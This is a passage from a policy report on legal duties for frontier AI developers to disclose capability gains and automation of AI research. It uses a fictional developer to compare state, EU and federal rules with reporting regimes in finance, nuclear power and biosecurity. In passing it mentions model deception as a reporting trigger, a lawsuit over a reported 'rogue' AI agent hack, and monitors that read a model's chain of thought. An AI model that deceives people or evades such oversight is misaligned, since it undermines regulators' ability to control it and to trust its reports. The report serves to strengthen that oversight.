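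Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines OpenAI's proposal and warns that if Congress overrode the states before CAISI had working test methods, the state duties would disappear before their replacement could function. The proposal would have CAISI track recursive self-improvement, which has no agreed measure. Khan argues that a duty to monitor something nobody can yet define cannot bind anyone. That seems slightly too strong, since a law could require raw figures before experts agree on how to interpret them, but the argument is still a good reason to keep the existing laws until a federal one works.

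### Larkfield doubles its speed and harms no one

Three cases show what a developer would report under these laws. In each, Larkfield is a large frontier developer that serves customers in all four jurisdictions, has signed the EU code, and sends its internal-use summaries at the end of each quarter. The cases also assume that the New York and Illinois laws have taken effect.

In the first case, Larkfield finds on 10 April that an unreleased model has doubled the pace of the company's research. Nobody has been harmed, and the model has behaved as intended. This is not a critical safety incident under any state's law, so Larkfield does not have to file an incident report. It does not have to publish a transparency report either, because it has not deployed the model.

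The next internal-use summaries are due on 30 June, 81 days later. California, New York and Illinois would learn of the doubling from them only if Larkfield had assessed it as a source of catastrophic risk and decided to mention it, and Larkfield would not have to give a number.

If Larkfield plans to release the model in September, it must also notify the European Commission. The deadline for this depends on the size of the training run and may have passed long before the research sped up. The model report in September, about five months after Larkfield's discovery, should discuss the model's ability to automate research if this contributes to a systemic risk. But the report wouldn't have to include the acceleration factor. The federal government would receive no information unless Larkfield volunteered it.

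### Larkfield builds better tools for a released model

In the second case, Larkfield does not change a released model's weights but gives the model better memory, new software tools and more time to work on each problem. Its score on a demanding hacking test rises from 20% to 60%. Larkfield offers the improved version to customers on 1 May.

The states require a new transparency report only if this is a "substantially modified version" of the model. It may not be, because the laws define a frontier model by its training and Larkfield has done no more training. But California and New York define an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which could support a broader reading that includes the tools.

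The framework must explain how the company decides when a modification is substantial, so Larkfield's own wording may determine whether it must report. If the framework counts changes in capability, the public report is due by 1 May, but if it counts only changes to the weights, Larkfield could argue that no report is due. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will matter well beyond the state. Regulators should make explicit whether a change in capability alone counts as a substantial modification.

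The EU code is clearer. If the tools materially undermine Larkfield's earlier case that the risks are acceptable, it must complete a new assessment and update the model report before 1 May. It must then send the update to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. If an outside company had built the tools, Larkfield would still have to update its report within a reasonable time of learning about the change. The states would probably require nothing from Larkfield in that case, because it would not have deployed a modified model.

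If Larkfield used the tools only internally, its quarterly summaries to the states would have to cover any assessment of the resulting catastrophic risk.

### Larkfield's unreleased model acquires a dangerous skill

In the third case, AI agents at Larkfield design a new training method, and the resulting model can give non-specialists expert-level help making a biological weapon. Larkfield's testers discover this on 2 April. They restrict access, and nobody misuses the model.

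This closely fits the biological part of the states' definition of catastrophic risk, but a dangerous skill alone isn't a critical safety incident. Without death, injury or deception by the model, neither California's 15-day deadline nor the 72-hour deadlines would apply. The 24-hour duty also applies only once there is such an incident. Larkfield would have to summarise any assessment of the risk from internal use by 30 June, 89 days after the discovery.

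The wording leaves another gap because the definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", but the summaries cover only risks from internal use. If Larkfield thinks the main danger is that someone will steal the weights, it could classify this as a storage risk and leave it out of the summaries, though a careful company would include it.

The summary may also reach the wrong officials. California's emergency office would need to alert people who understand biological weapons, many of whom work for the federal government. SB 53 expressly allows the office to share incident reports, but its sharing provision doesn't mention internal-use summaries. Illinois's law has the same omission. New York's law expressly allows its office to share the summaries with other government bodies.

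If the new method from automated research was very efficient, it could produce a more dangerous model that the state reporting rules don't cover. Suppose Larkfield trained the model from scratch with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. The company would still be a large frontier developer because of its earlier models, but this model would not count as a frontier model under any of the three state laws, so its dangerous skill would trigger no report. The model would exceed the EU's threshold, but Larkfield would have to notify early only if the Act treated this unreleased model as covered.

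Current federal rules would not require Larkfield to tell anyone. Under Biden's order, the company would have had to report the results of its biological tests if the model had used more than 10²⁶ calculations. But the more efficient model might have used too little compute to meet the order's general reporting threshold, despite the danger.

However, all three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. If a journalist asked and Larkfield denied having found any dangerous biological skills in the model, it could be fined, even though it had no duty to announce the discovery.

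### Filings and enforcement so far

California's portal is open, but nobody outside the government can tell how many internal-use summaries it has received or how detailed they are. The office's first annual incident report is due on 1 January 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists none filed so far.

The first public allegation of a violation concerned a released model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance". The dispute was about the duty to follow a published framework, not the duty to report internal risks.

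California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents involving its models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026). In November he sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the Hugging Face hack, as CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports. The case may establish what safeguards a developer owes the public but is unlikely to settle when a developer must report a capability gain. There appears to be no public record of a fine under SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

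California could also correct its compute threshold. By 1 January 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, and it must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. A definition that included highly capable models trained with less computing power would bring Larkfield's efficient model back under the law. The required review doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so even then Larkfield could wait until its next quarterly summary to mention the biological skill.

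## Notification rules in finance, cybersecurity, nuclear power and biology

Larkfield could wait 89 days to tell a state about its model's biological skill. An American nuclear plant that finds a fault in a key safety system may have only eight hours to tell the federal regulator, even if the fault caused no accident. Listed companies, operators of computer networks and laboratories that study dangerous pathogens also have to report certain events or findings. These rules are older than the AI laws, so people have had time to find their flaws.

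### Listed companies and the reasonable investor

US securities law combines scheduled reports with event notices. Listed companies file an annual report and three quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which makes them public. Larger companies have 40 days to file each quarterly report and the rest have 45, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report every six months instead. *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* (Brady, Breheny and colleagues, 2026) calls this potentially the most significant change to periodic reporting since 1970. It was still a proposal in late October, according to *A one-person quorum* (Behar, 2026), an opinion piece critical of the agency.

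A company must report certain events, such as a bankruptcy, without waiting for its next quarterly report. It does so by filing a notice called Form 8-K, usually within four business days. Counting starts on the next business day, so a notice about a Friday event is due the following Thursday (WilmerHale, *Keeping Current with Form 8-K*, 2024).

For cyberattacks, by contrast, a 2023 rule starts the four days when the company itself determines that an attack was material. A company could postpone its deadline by postponing that decision, so the SEC requires companies to decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the attack (Skadden, 2023). An AI law that relied on an officer's judgment would need a similar requirement.

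The definition of "material" comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), a case about what two companies had told shareholders before a vote on a takeover. A lower court had treated as material any fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court required a substantial likelihood that the shareholder *would* consider it important, and warned that a lower bar might lead managers afraid of lawsuits to "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". The court later added, in *Basic v. Levinson*, that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size.

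A company can legally keep quiet about a material fact unless a rule requires disclosure or its silence would make something else it said misleading. The list of events on Form 8-K therefore matters a great deal, and it doesn't include a jump in the speed of research.

Companies soon began using the cyberattack entry for attacks they had not found to be material. SEC staff asked them to file those notices under a different heading, to avoid "dilut[ing] the value" of the serious ones (JD Supra). Industry associations have since asked the SEC to abolish the requirement, arguing that it forces companies to disclose too early, gives investors less useful information and exposes companies to lawsuits over incomplete filings (LexBlog). Much of this trouble comes from making the first notice public, and a confidential notice to a regulator would avoid most of it.

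### Cyberattacks and incomplete first reports

Other cybersecurity rules require organisations to report first to the government. In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which covers organisations in sectors such as energy, water and health care. They would have to report a serious incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

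Organisations often know little about an attack after 72 hours, so the statute also requires them to update their reports when they learn something substantial. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires reports in stages, with an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. Larkfield's event notice and the fuller account after it could follow similar stages.

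CIRCIA's reporting requirements are not yet in force. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline for a final one. The final rule went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still awaiting approval on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). More than four years after the law passed, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Congress left CISA to decide exactly who must report and what counts as a serious incident, and many commenters wanted narrower definitions. A law on disclosing AI capability gains could be delayed for just as long if it left an agency to decide how to measure gains and set the reporting threshold.

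Reporting rules also overlap: one incident at a power or water company can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition (Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*). The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final CIRCIA rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026)). Larkfield already faces three state laws and the EU's, so Congress would do better to give it one form that every regulator accepts than to add a fifth deadline.

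CISA's new reporting form, announced on 9 November, collects details of attackers' behaviour using a standard catalogue called MITRE ATT&CK, so that analysts can spot the same campaign in reports from different organisations. A form for reporting AI capability gains would need a similar shared vocabulary. AI developers have none for automated research, so one company may call an experiment "led by AI" when another would call it "assisted".

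### Nuclear plants and graded deadlines

American nuclear plants have the shortest deadlines, and these depend on severity. Each plant has a list of emergency action levels, which are conditions set in advance, such as a radiation reading or a loss of cooling water. Once instruments show that the plant has reached one, operators have 15 minutes to declare an emergency. The main deadlines in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules are:

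| What has happened | Deadline | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|
| Operators declare an emergency | 15 minutes | State and local authorities |
| Operators declare an emergency | Straight after that call, and within 1 hour | The commission |
| The plant begins a shutdown that its safety limits require | 4 hours | The commission |
| Staff find a fault that could have stopped a key safety system from working | 8 hours | The commission |
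| Most serious events and faults, in a written analysis | 60 days | The commission |

A nuclear plant's operator must report within eight hours of discovering that the plant was less safe than people had thought, even if there has been no accident. A second report is due within 60 days, so engineers have time to find the cause. The operator can retract a notice that turns out to be a false alarm, which makes it easier to report before everyone is sure.

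Much of the US system for reporting nuclear plant emergencies dates from the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators took almost three hours to declare an emergency, and their first call to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regional office reached an answering service. In 1980 the commission required plants to report certain events within an hour, but plants then sent in many reports of little importance, so it narrowed the list of reportable events in 1983. In 2000 it relaxed several deadlines and extended the time for written reports from 30 days to 60.

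In 2018 the nuclear industry's trade association petitioned the commission to go further and end immediate notices for events that are not emergencies, partly because the commission already has inspectors at each plant. No government has inspectors at AI developers, so an AI regulator would depend much more on notices from developers. The nuclear deadlines may also change, since President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the commission's rules in May 2025.

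### Worrying results in the laboratory

Reporting rules for research on dangerous pathogens are the closest match to a duty to disclose AI capability gains, because they can require a report based on an experimental result, even if nobody has fallen ill and no pathogen has escaped.

The US government began building these rules after two teams made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. The government's biosecurity advisers reviewed the work in late 2011, after the papers had been submitted to journals, so the only decision left was what to publish. They first recommended withholding details, then reversed themselves a few months later.

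A policy that took effect in 2015 moved the review earlier. It covered 15 pathogens and toxins and seven worrying effects, such as a pathogen spreading more easily or infecting new hosts. A scientist had to tell a review committee at their institution as soon as an experiment produced one of these effects, or could reasonably be expected to. The institution had 30 days after the committee's review to tell the agency funding the work. If the committee found that the research could readily be misused to cause serious harm, the institution had 90 days to draft a plan for reducing the risk. A broader policy replaced this one in May 2025, and in the same week Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the new policy.

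The wording "could reasonably be expected to" is useful for AI. Larkfield could often predict that a planned training run would produce a model that was much better at research, and a rule with this wording would require it to disclose that before starting the run.

Funders can also set a numerical threshold. In 2016 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) attached a condition to a grant held by EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that studied bat coronaviruses with a laboratory in Wuhan. If an engineered virus grew more than ten times as much as the strain it came from, the researchers had to stop experiments with it and send NIH the data. The condition specified a measure, a baseline, a threshold and a recipient, which are most of the parts of a disclosure duty for AI.

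Even so, NIH and EcoHealth disagreed about whether a result had crossed the threshold. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that mice infected with an engineered virus became sicker than those infected with the original. (NIH said the viruses in the study were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source.) EcoHealth replied that it had included the data in its 2018 annual report, and that the experiment had measured the virus's genetic material, not its growth. EcoHealth had submitted its next annual report, due in 2019, almost two years late. The government suspended EcoHealth's funding in 2024 and in January 2025 barred it from federal funding for five years.

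This dispute resembles the one over Anthropic's doubling, although virologists have much better measurements than AI researchers do. It also shows the danger of relying on one party to recognise the trigger, since NIH had little independent knowledge of the laboratory's work. But NIH could cut off funding. Frontier developers pay for their own research, so a government would need a law to impose the same condition on them.

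### Units, records and recognisable events

An AI law could copy several of these mechanisms directly, though thresholds are much harder to copy. It could require a prompt finding, accept a short first notice, set shorter deadlines for more serious cases and let companies retract mistaken notices. It could also have the duty begin with a worrying result, as the pathogen rules do.

Companies report money in dollars, under accounting rules that auditors know, and nuclear operators read radiation levels from calibrated instruments. Larkfield's index points, by contrast, depend on which tests the index includes. METR's estimates for Anthropic were 1.4 or 1.9 depending on the analyst. If a reactor's readings varied in the same way, a 15-minute deadline would make no sense.

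The older regimes also have long records. The more than 90 American reactors add over 900 reactor-years of experience each decade, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could review two decades of notices before relaxing its deadlines. By contrast, only a handful of companies train frontier models, and heavy automation of their research began only a year or two ago. A first threshold for AI will probably be wrong, so a legislature should make it easy to revise.

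The third difference is that a bankruptcy, a ransom demand or a reactor shutdown is hard to miss. Outsiders can sometimes detect a nuclear accident before the authorities announce it, as workers at a Swedish plant did in April 1986 when they found fallout from Chernobyl. A speed-up in AI research leaves no such trace outside the company, and people inside may recognise it only months later, from a trend line fitted to a few scores.

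### Governing AI through securities disclosure

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI disclosure rules modeled on the SEC's rules for cyberattacks, without capability thresholds. Companies would describe how they use and oversee AI in a section of the annual report, and would report material AI incidents under a new item on Form 8-K. The SEC would also publish guidance on what counts as material and prosecute misleading claims about AI.

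Under this proposal, the trigger would be an effect on the business, such as a model mispricing loans, an outage interrupting a service, or the sudden loss of another company's model on which a product depends. A change in a model would not count by itself. The stated reason is that investors, courts and legislators already understand such effects, whereas technical thresholds are arbitrary.

Their evidence that companies disclose too little is fairly good. They collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings from between November 2022 and September 2025 and found that few mentioned safety. An AI model classed the tone of the filings with enough text as positive in 4,952 cases, negative in 1,367 and neutral in 1,121.

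The proposal would also have companies watch for statistically significant departures from past figures, such as a jump in harmful outputs or loan defaults. A departure would prompt the company's lawyers to consider whether it was material. This approach would also work outside securities law. Larkfield, for example, could treat an acceleration factor of 1.5 as a signal that a named officer must make a decision and record it.

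When the proposal came out, OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies, and most of these rules did not apply to them. Strauss and colleagues wanted to reverse a 2012 law that made it easier for large companies to stay private, partly by raising the usual limit on registered shareholders from 500 to 2,000. Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public. Its statement to investors that it had met its threshold shows that securities law can lead companies to disclose information about the speed of research.

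Investors and the public have different interests, though. Suppose Larkfield is worth $100 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that costs other people $10 trillion. The expected harm to the public is $10 billion. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, so their expected loss is at most $100 million, or 0.1% of the company's value. A reasonable investor might well ignore that. The same investor might care a great deal if the company's research doubled in speed, but mainly as a reason to buy shares.

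In April, Larkfield would not have to file the proposed notice for its faster research or its model's biological skill, because neither has yet affected customers, operations or results, though it might have to file one for a long outage. Securities disclosure is a useful supplement, particularly because misleading investors is already illegal, but a rule meant to protect the public has to be based on what a reasonable official responsible for safety would want to know.

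### An early-warning system modelled on software security

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published a proposal closer to that aim in June 2024. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) borrows from the way security researchers report software flaws. They tell the software's maker privately, which gives the maker time to fix the flaw before the details become public.

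The proposed system has three roles. Finders, such as company staff, government testers and independent researchers, discover that a model has a dangerous capability. A coordinator collects and sorts the reports and sends each one to the right people. Defenders act on the reports, for example by restricting access to the model or preparing the agencies that would respond to an attack. Developers would have to report test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and other finders could report voluntarily.

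The coordinator would be a new office in the Commerce Department with 15 staff and a budget of $8 million a year. The authors expected it to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports annually, which works out at $8,000 to $80,000 per report. It would collect reports of dangerous capabilities rather than incidents. The authors also considered incident reporting valuable, but wanted their system to help prevent the most serious incidents.

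The plan relied partly on the reporting duties in President Biden's 2023 order. Its authors warned that the next administration might overturn them, and Trump revoked the order seven months later. They also expected better algorithms to undermine the compute threshold and suggested that officials might have to lower it to 10²⁵ calculations, which would have covered Larkfield's efficient model, trained with 5 × 10²⁵.

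The comparison with software flaws is limited. The danger from a software flaw falls as customers install the maker's patch. Larkfield can restrict access to a model that helps people make biological weapons, but a rival may build a similar one within months. An early report mostly gives defenders time to prepare.

The plan would also have missed Larkfield's first case, the doubling in research speed. It was designed to catch capabilities such as hacking, helping with weapons, and a model copying itself and spreading. To protect trade secrets, reports would have left out training techniques, which may be the best evidence of why research had sped up. Kraprayoon and colleagues described their system as a "fire alarm", better at reacting to large, sudden jumps. They thought the government would eventually need continuous monitoring to follow gradual improvements, including those that come after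 training.

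## What a report should contain

An early-warning office could do little with a notice from Larkfield that gave only an acceleration factor of 2.4. Officials would not know whether the faster pace was likely to last, how sure the company was of the figure, or whether anyone at Larkfield still understood the research.

### What the speed-up leaves out

The cause of a gain is the best guide to what happens next. Larkfield's index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 24. If the extra 14 points came from a one-off purchase of chips, progress would probably slow again once researchers had found the easy gains from the new chips. If they came from AI agents, and each new model made better agents, the pace could keep rising. Most real gains will have several causes, so the company should estimate how much each contributed and admit how rough the estimates are. Suppose Larkfield attributes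 9 of the 14 points to AI. Without AI it would still be gaining 15 points a year, so AI has made its progress 1.6 times as fast, which is less than the total increase of 2.4 times.

Officials also need the margin of error. Larkfield calculated its rate from two scores taken three months apart. If each score has a standard error of 1 point, the 6-point gain between them has a standard error of about 1.4 points and a 95% confidence interval of 3.2 to 8.8. The acceleration factor could then be anything from 1.3, which an official might only note for the record, to 3.5, which might prompt an emergency meeting.

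The same speed-up is more dangerous if nobody checks the work, and a company can claim to review everything while checking very little. If Larkfield asks one engineer to approve 300 AI-written changes in an eight-hour day, the engineer has 96 seconds for each.

Safety work can fall behind in a similar way. Suppose Larkfield spends six weeks on safety tests for each generation of models. When a generation took six months, testing took up 23% of that time. Now a generation takes two and a half months, and the same tests take up 55%. Larkfield has to test faster, test models in parallel or do less testing, and it should report which it chose.

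Progress in safety research is harder to report because the field has few agreed scores. A company can give the share of its staff and computing power that goes to safety, but this measures effort, not results. Monitoring is a partial exception. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators of how well people can supervise a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Two cover whether the reasoning is in natural language and whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. The other two cover how often monitors detect bad behaviour and how much the reasoning helps them. The paper found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind fully discloses all four.

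Finally, a report should list the precautions the gain has triggered, or say that there are none. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its threshold and was still evaluating the implications, so investors had to guess what the company would do differently.

### Fifteen disclosures about internal models

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of facts that companies could include in the summaries and model reports that existing laws require. The list covers any model that does important work on a company's research or infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. This scope works better here than Stix and colleagues' narrower definition, because a public model with good internal tools can speed up research as much as a secret one.

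The list has 15 items in four categories:

| Category | What the developer would disclose | Benefit | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; their scores on a few tests of research ability; their share of the company's internal AI use; where their abilities differ from those of public models | Shows the likely risks and the pace of progress | Rivals learn about strategy or a new training run, and may speed up in response |
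| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they work without human steering; what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how | Shows how much damage an accident could do | Rivals learn new uses, and little oversight looks bad |
| Safety measures | Which safeguards are in place; how the company has tried to defeat them; how the models score on tests of misbehaviour and ease of monitoring | Gives evidence that safeguards work, and lets outside experts find gaps | Attackers learn where the weaknesses are |
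| Governance | Banned uses; rules for staff; which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond; how it updates its practices; who has access | Shows who controls the models and whether the company has thought about the risks | Embarrassment, and a reason not to look too closely |

Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these drawbacks by publishing general summaries and giving the details to regulators. They are less sure this would work for embarrassment. A company that must disclose what it finds has a reason to stop testing, so a law should also require some tests. California's duty to summarise "any assessment" gives companies the same reason to stop testing.

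The paper gives four priorities for companies unwilling to disclose everything: the behaviours a company monitors and its planned responses, the capability gap between internal and public models, the safeguards, and the share of training changes that experts review. It argues that disclosing these would bring large benefits with little burden, partly because companies already publish or must report similar information.

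None of the four items measures how fast research is progressing. The capability gap comes closest, but it depends on when a company releases its models. At the end of March, Larkfield's internal model is 6 points ahead of its public one. If Larkfield released the model the next day, the gap would fall to zero while its research continued at the same pace. The full list also lacks an acceleration factor, although a regulator could calculate one from regular test scores.

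Charnock and colleagues propose a report every 90 days or after a significant change in how a company uses its internal models, whichever comes first. The second condition matters because a quarterly report can easily arrive too late. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

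What counts as significant is still unsettled. Charnock and colleagues discuss that report's suggestion that a company update its own report whenever something undermines its earlier argument that internal use is safe, and write more when capability or risk has risen more. In a quarter with little change, the company could mostly reaffirm its previous report. They would still require a company to report new uses in sensitive work, even if it thought its earlier argument covered them.

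### A quarterly filing on automated research

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law that goes further by proposing a separate filing on research automation. The requirement would cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A spending test seems better suited to this purpose than the state laws' revenue test, which would miss a well-funded company that sold nothing and used its models only for research. The regulator would have to review the compute threshold regularly and eventually adopt a definition based on capabilities.

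Each covered developer would file quarterly figures on how far it had automated its research. A developer that discovered a material change between filings would have four business days to report it, a schedule the group adapted from securities law. The extra filing would contain measures of the gain in automation and any responses the change had triggered under the company's safety framework.

This trigger depends on how much of the research is automated, not on how fast capabilities improve. Larkfield would have to file early if agents took over most of its experiments, even if progress stayed at 10 points a year, but not if its human researchers discovered a training method that doubled that pace. This suits a government worried about losing oversight, but one that wants time to prepare for new capabilities would need a second trigger based on speed.

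The law would set four broad categories of research activity, and the regulator would write the detailed measurement rules. The blueprint names only one category, which covers safety, evaluation and oversight. The regulator could then update the rules as the technology changes, but CISA's cyberattack rule shows how long rulemaking can take.

The main figure in each category would be the share of computing power used for autonomous work. Companies could add their own estimates, such as the hours of researcher time the AI replaced, but only as a supplement. This order makes sense because computing logs are much easier to audit than estimates of time saved.

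Even so, the figure depends heavily on what counts as autonomous work. Suppose Larkfield uses 15% of its research computing to run agents, 20% for experiments that agents designed and launched, 5% for experiments that people designed, and 60% for one large training run. Counting only the agents gives 15%, and adding their experiments gives 35%. If an agent also proposed the recipe for the large run and a manager approved it, a broad definition would include that run too, giving 95%. The measurement rules would have to define autonomous work before anyone could compare two companies.

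Developers would also report what share of autonomous outputs a person had examined. A small random sample can miss rare problems. Suppose Larkfield's agents make 40,000 changes in a quarter, and 20 of them have a serious flaw. If people examine a random 2% of the changes, they have a 33% chance of looking at at least one flawed change (1 − 0.98²⁰). If they examine 10%, the chance is 88%, and they may still overlook the flaw. A company should therefore give separate rates for routine code and for changes that affect its next model.

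Alongside these rates, each filing would assess whether human oversight was meaningful. The blueprint's test has four parts:

- People can step in before AI outputs enter the wider research process, and they actually do.
- The supervisor has enough time to assess or verify each distinct automated action.
- The supervisor has the information and resources to check that the system is safe.
- Review procedures keep people in material control of the AI's autonomous decisions.

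The second part is very demanding. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam writes, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." A developer where this was normal would probably fail this part, and a test that every company fails would not distinguish careful companies from careless ones. It would help if developers reported each part separately for each kind of work. They would have some reason to answer honestly, since the blueprint rules out penalizing them just for a truthful disclosure.

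In late October the group proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, connects the framework's timing to the work of Jay Clayton's federal task force, which was shaping the government's relationship with developers. The framework's main addition seems to be its focus on disclosure. The August blueprint had combined disclosure with binding safety standards and government inspections, so a worrying filing could lead to an inspection. Congress might find disclosure alone easier to accept, but a law that required only disclosure would not provide for those inspections.

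### What IFP would leave voluntary

IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) has the longest list of useful figures. It groups them into five kinds: the science of AI and general capabilities, abilities relevant to research, each company's own use of automation, risk management and incidents, and the documents that set out how a model should behave.

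The third group of figures would do most to explain a speed-up. Companies would break their progress down into effective compute and its sources, including pretraining, later training, and better algorithms, data and software around the model. They would compare the computing power used for AI-designed and human-designed experiments, and state how often people review or correct each type of task. With these figures, an outsider could challenge Larkfield's claim that AI caused 9 of its 14 extra points.

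But IFP wants companies to publish the first three groups voluntarily and recommends against a legal mandate. It would have Congress require transparency about risk management, incidents and model behaviour documents, along with protection for whistleblowers. Companies could therefore choose not to disclose the cause of a speed-up, which is the hardest part for outsiders to work out. IFP also argues that the public interest in company-level figures outweighs commercial concerns, which seems to support a mandate more than a voluntary request.

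Two federal bills that IFP supports in part would require some of this disclosure. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require periodic confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, much as the state laws do. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, comes closer to a duty to disclose capability gains. It would require a report on any internal model that has shown, "when unprompted", that it can substantially speed up or automate AI development. The words "when unprompted" could make this requirement very narrow. It might not cover Larkfield's agents, for example, because they speed up research on instructions from staff.

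The three proposals cover different parts of what officials need:

| What officials need | Charnock and colleagues | Americans for Responsible Innovation | IFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Test scores at least every 90 days | Measures of automation, not of progress | Rate of capability growth |
| Cause | Internal models' share of AI use | Share of computing power for autonomous work | Breakdown of progress by source |
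| Margin of error | Not listed | Left to measurement rules | Not listed |
| Human review | Share of training changes that experts review | Share of outputs that people examine, and the four-part test | How often people review or correct each type of task |
| Safety work | Tests of misbehaviour and safeguards | One of the four categories | Risk management practices |
| Precautions | Safeguards and planned responses | Responses activated by the change | Actions taken under the company's framework |
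| Legal force | Guidance for companies and regulators | Mandatory | Mandatory only for risk management, incidents and behaviour documents |

A good law could take the filing schedule from Americans for Responsible Innovation, the breakdown of causes from IFP, and the questions about safeguards from Charnock and colleagues. It would have to add its own requirement to report the margin of error.

### Testing whether people understand the work

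All three proposals measure human review, but a person can approve work without understanding it. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test understanding directly. Auditors choose a piece of research, such as a change to a training recipe, and study it before telling the team. They then call a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes at short notice. The researchers may use AI to find and display their work, but they have to answer the auditors' questions themselves.

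At least one team member must be able to answer each important question. The standard is highest for the design, the code's behaviour and the reasons for key decisions. The team only needs to be familiar with the results and their analysis, though that familiarity must be good. Nobody has to explain why the model behaves as it does, since researchers often don't know. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail based on what the team understood when it approved the work, so last-minute study should not help.

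If a fraction *f* of a company's projects would fail an audit, the chance of finding at least one failure in *n* random audits is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A 99% chance takes 17 audits if the failure rate is 25%, and 90 if it is 5%. A clean result from a small number of audits is therefore weak evidence of a low failure rate. If Larkfield passed all 17, its true failure rate could still be as high as 16% (at 95% confidence). A report should give the number of audits and how the auditors chose the projects, along with the grades.

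Between audits, companies could track signs of attention, such as how precisely researchers specify tasks, how often they question an agent's work and how long they spend inspecting it. Bodkin and colleagues tried one group of measures based on code review on more than 2,000 open-source AI projects. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the period from late 2025 to June 2026.

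People continued to review about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. But the number of human comments per thousand lines of code fell to 46% of its earlier level for those changes and to 36% for changes with detectable AI use. The median regular contributor also submitted 183% more code, so reviewers may have been writing about as many comments as before and spreading them over far more code. A report that gave only the share of changes with a human review would not have shown the drop in comments per line.

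The comment rate doesn't prove poor understanding either, since better code needs fewer corrections and AI reviewers may catch mistakes first. Open-source projects also differ from frontier developers, and detectable AI use is only a minimum estimate of actual use. Bodkin and colleagues treat such figures as a way to decide where to audit. No developer has tried these audits yet, so nobody knows what failure rate is normal.

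### A specimen notice

Companies already have some of the figures a good report needs. *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) describes two disclosures from leading developers in a single week in September. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic has published figures on AI's role in its research and on its ability to oversee agents, while OpenAI has published how often people must intervene in tasks of different lengths. Neither company has published a measure of whether its staff understand the work, or a value at which its figures would trigger limits.

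In the fictional notice below, Larkfield tells the regulator on 14 April about a speed-up it found on 10 April. The right-hand column is not part of the notice and shows whether a real company could supply each line today. A law should allow "not yet known" as an answer, with a date for the missing figure, because a company with a four-day deadline would otherwise have a reason to guess.

| Line | Larkfield's entry | Could a company fill it in today? |
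|---|---|---|
| Finding | From January to March, our models improved 2.4 times as fast as before | Yes, if it tests its models regularly |
| Measure and baseline | Capability index: 24 points a year, against 10 in the previous two years | Yes, but companies would choose different indices |
| Margin of error | 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 3.5, from two scores; we will have a third in May | Yes |
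| Cause | Of the extra 14 points a year, about 9 come from AI, 3 from more chips and 2 from better data; AI's part could be anywhere from 4 to 12 | Only as a rough estimate |
| Model involved | An internal model, in research use since January; we plan to release it in September | Yes |
| Autonomous work | 35% of research computing, up from 12% in December; includes agents and the experiments they launched | Partly; the logs exist, but there is no shared definition |
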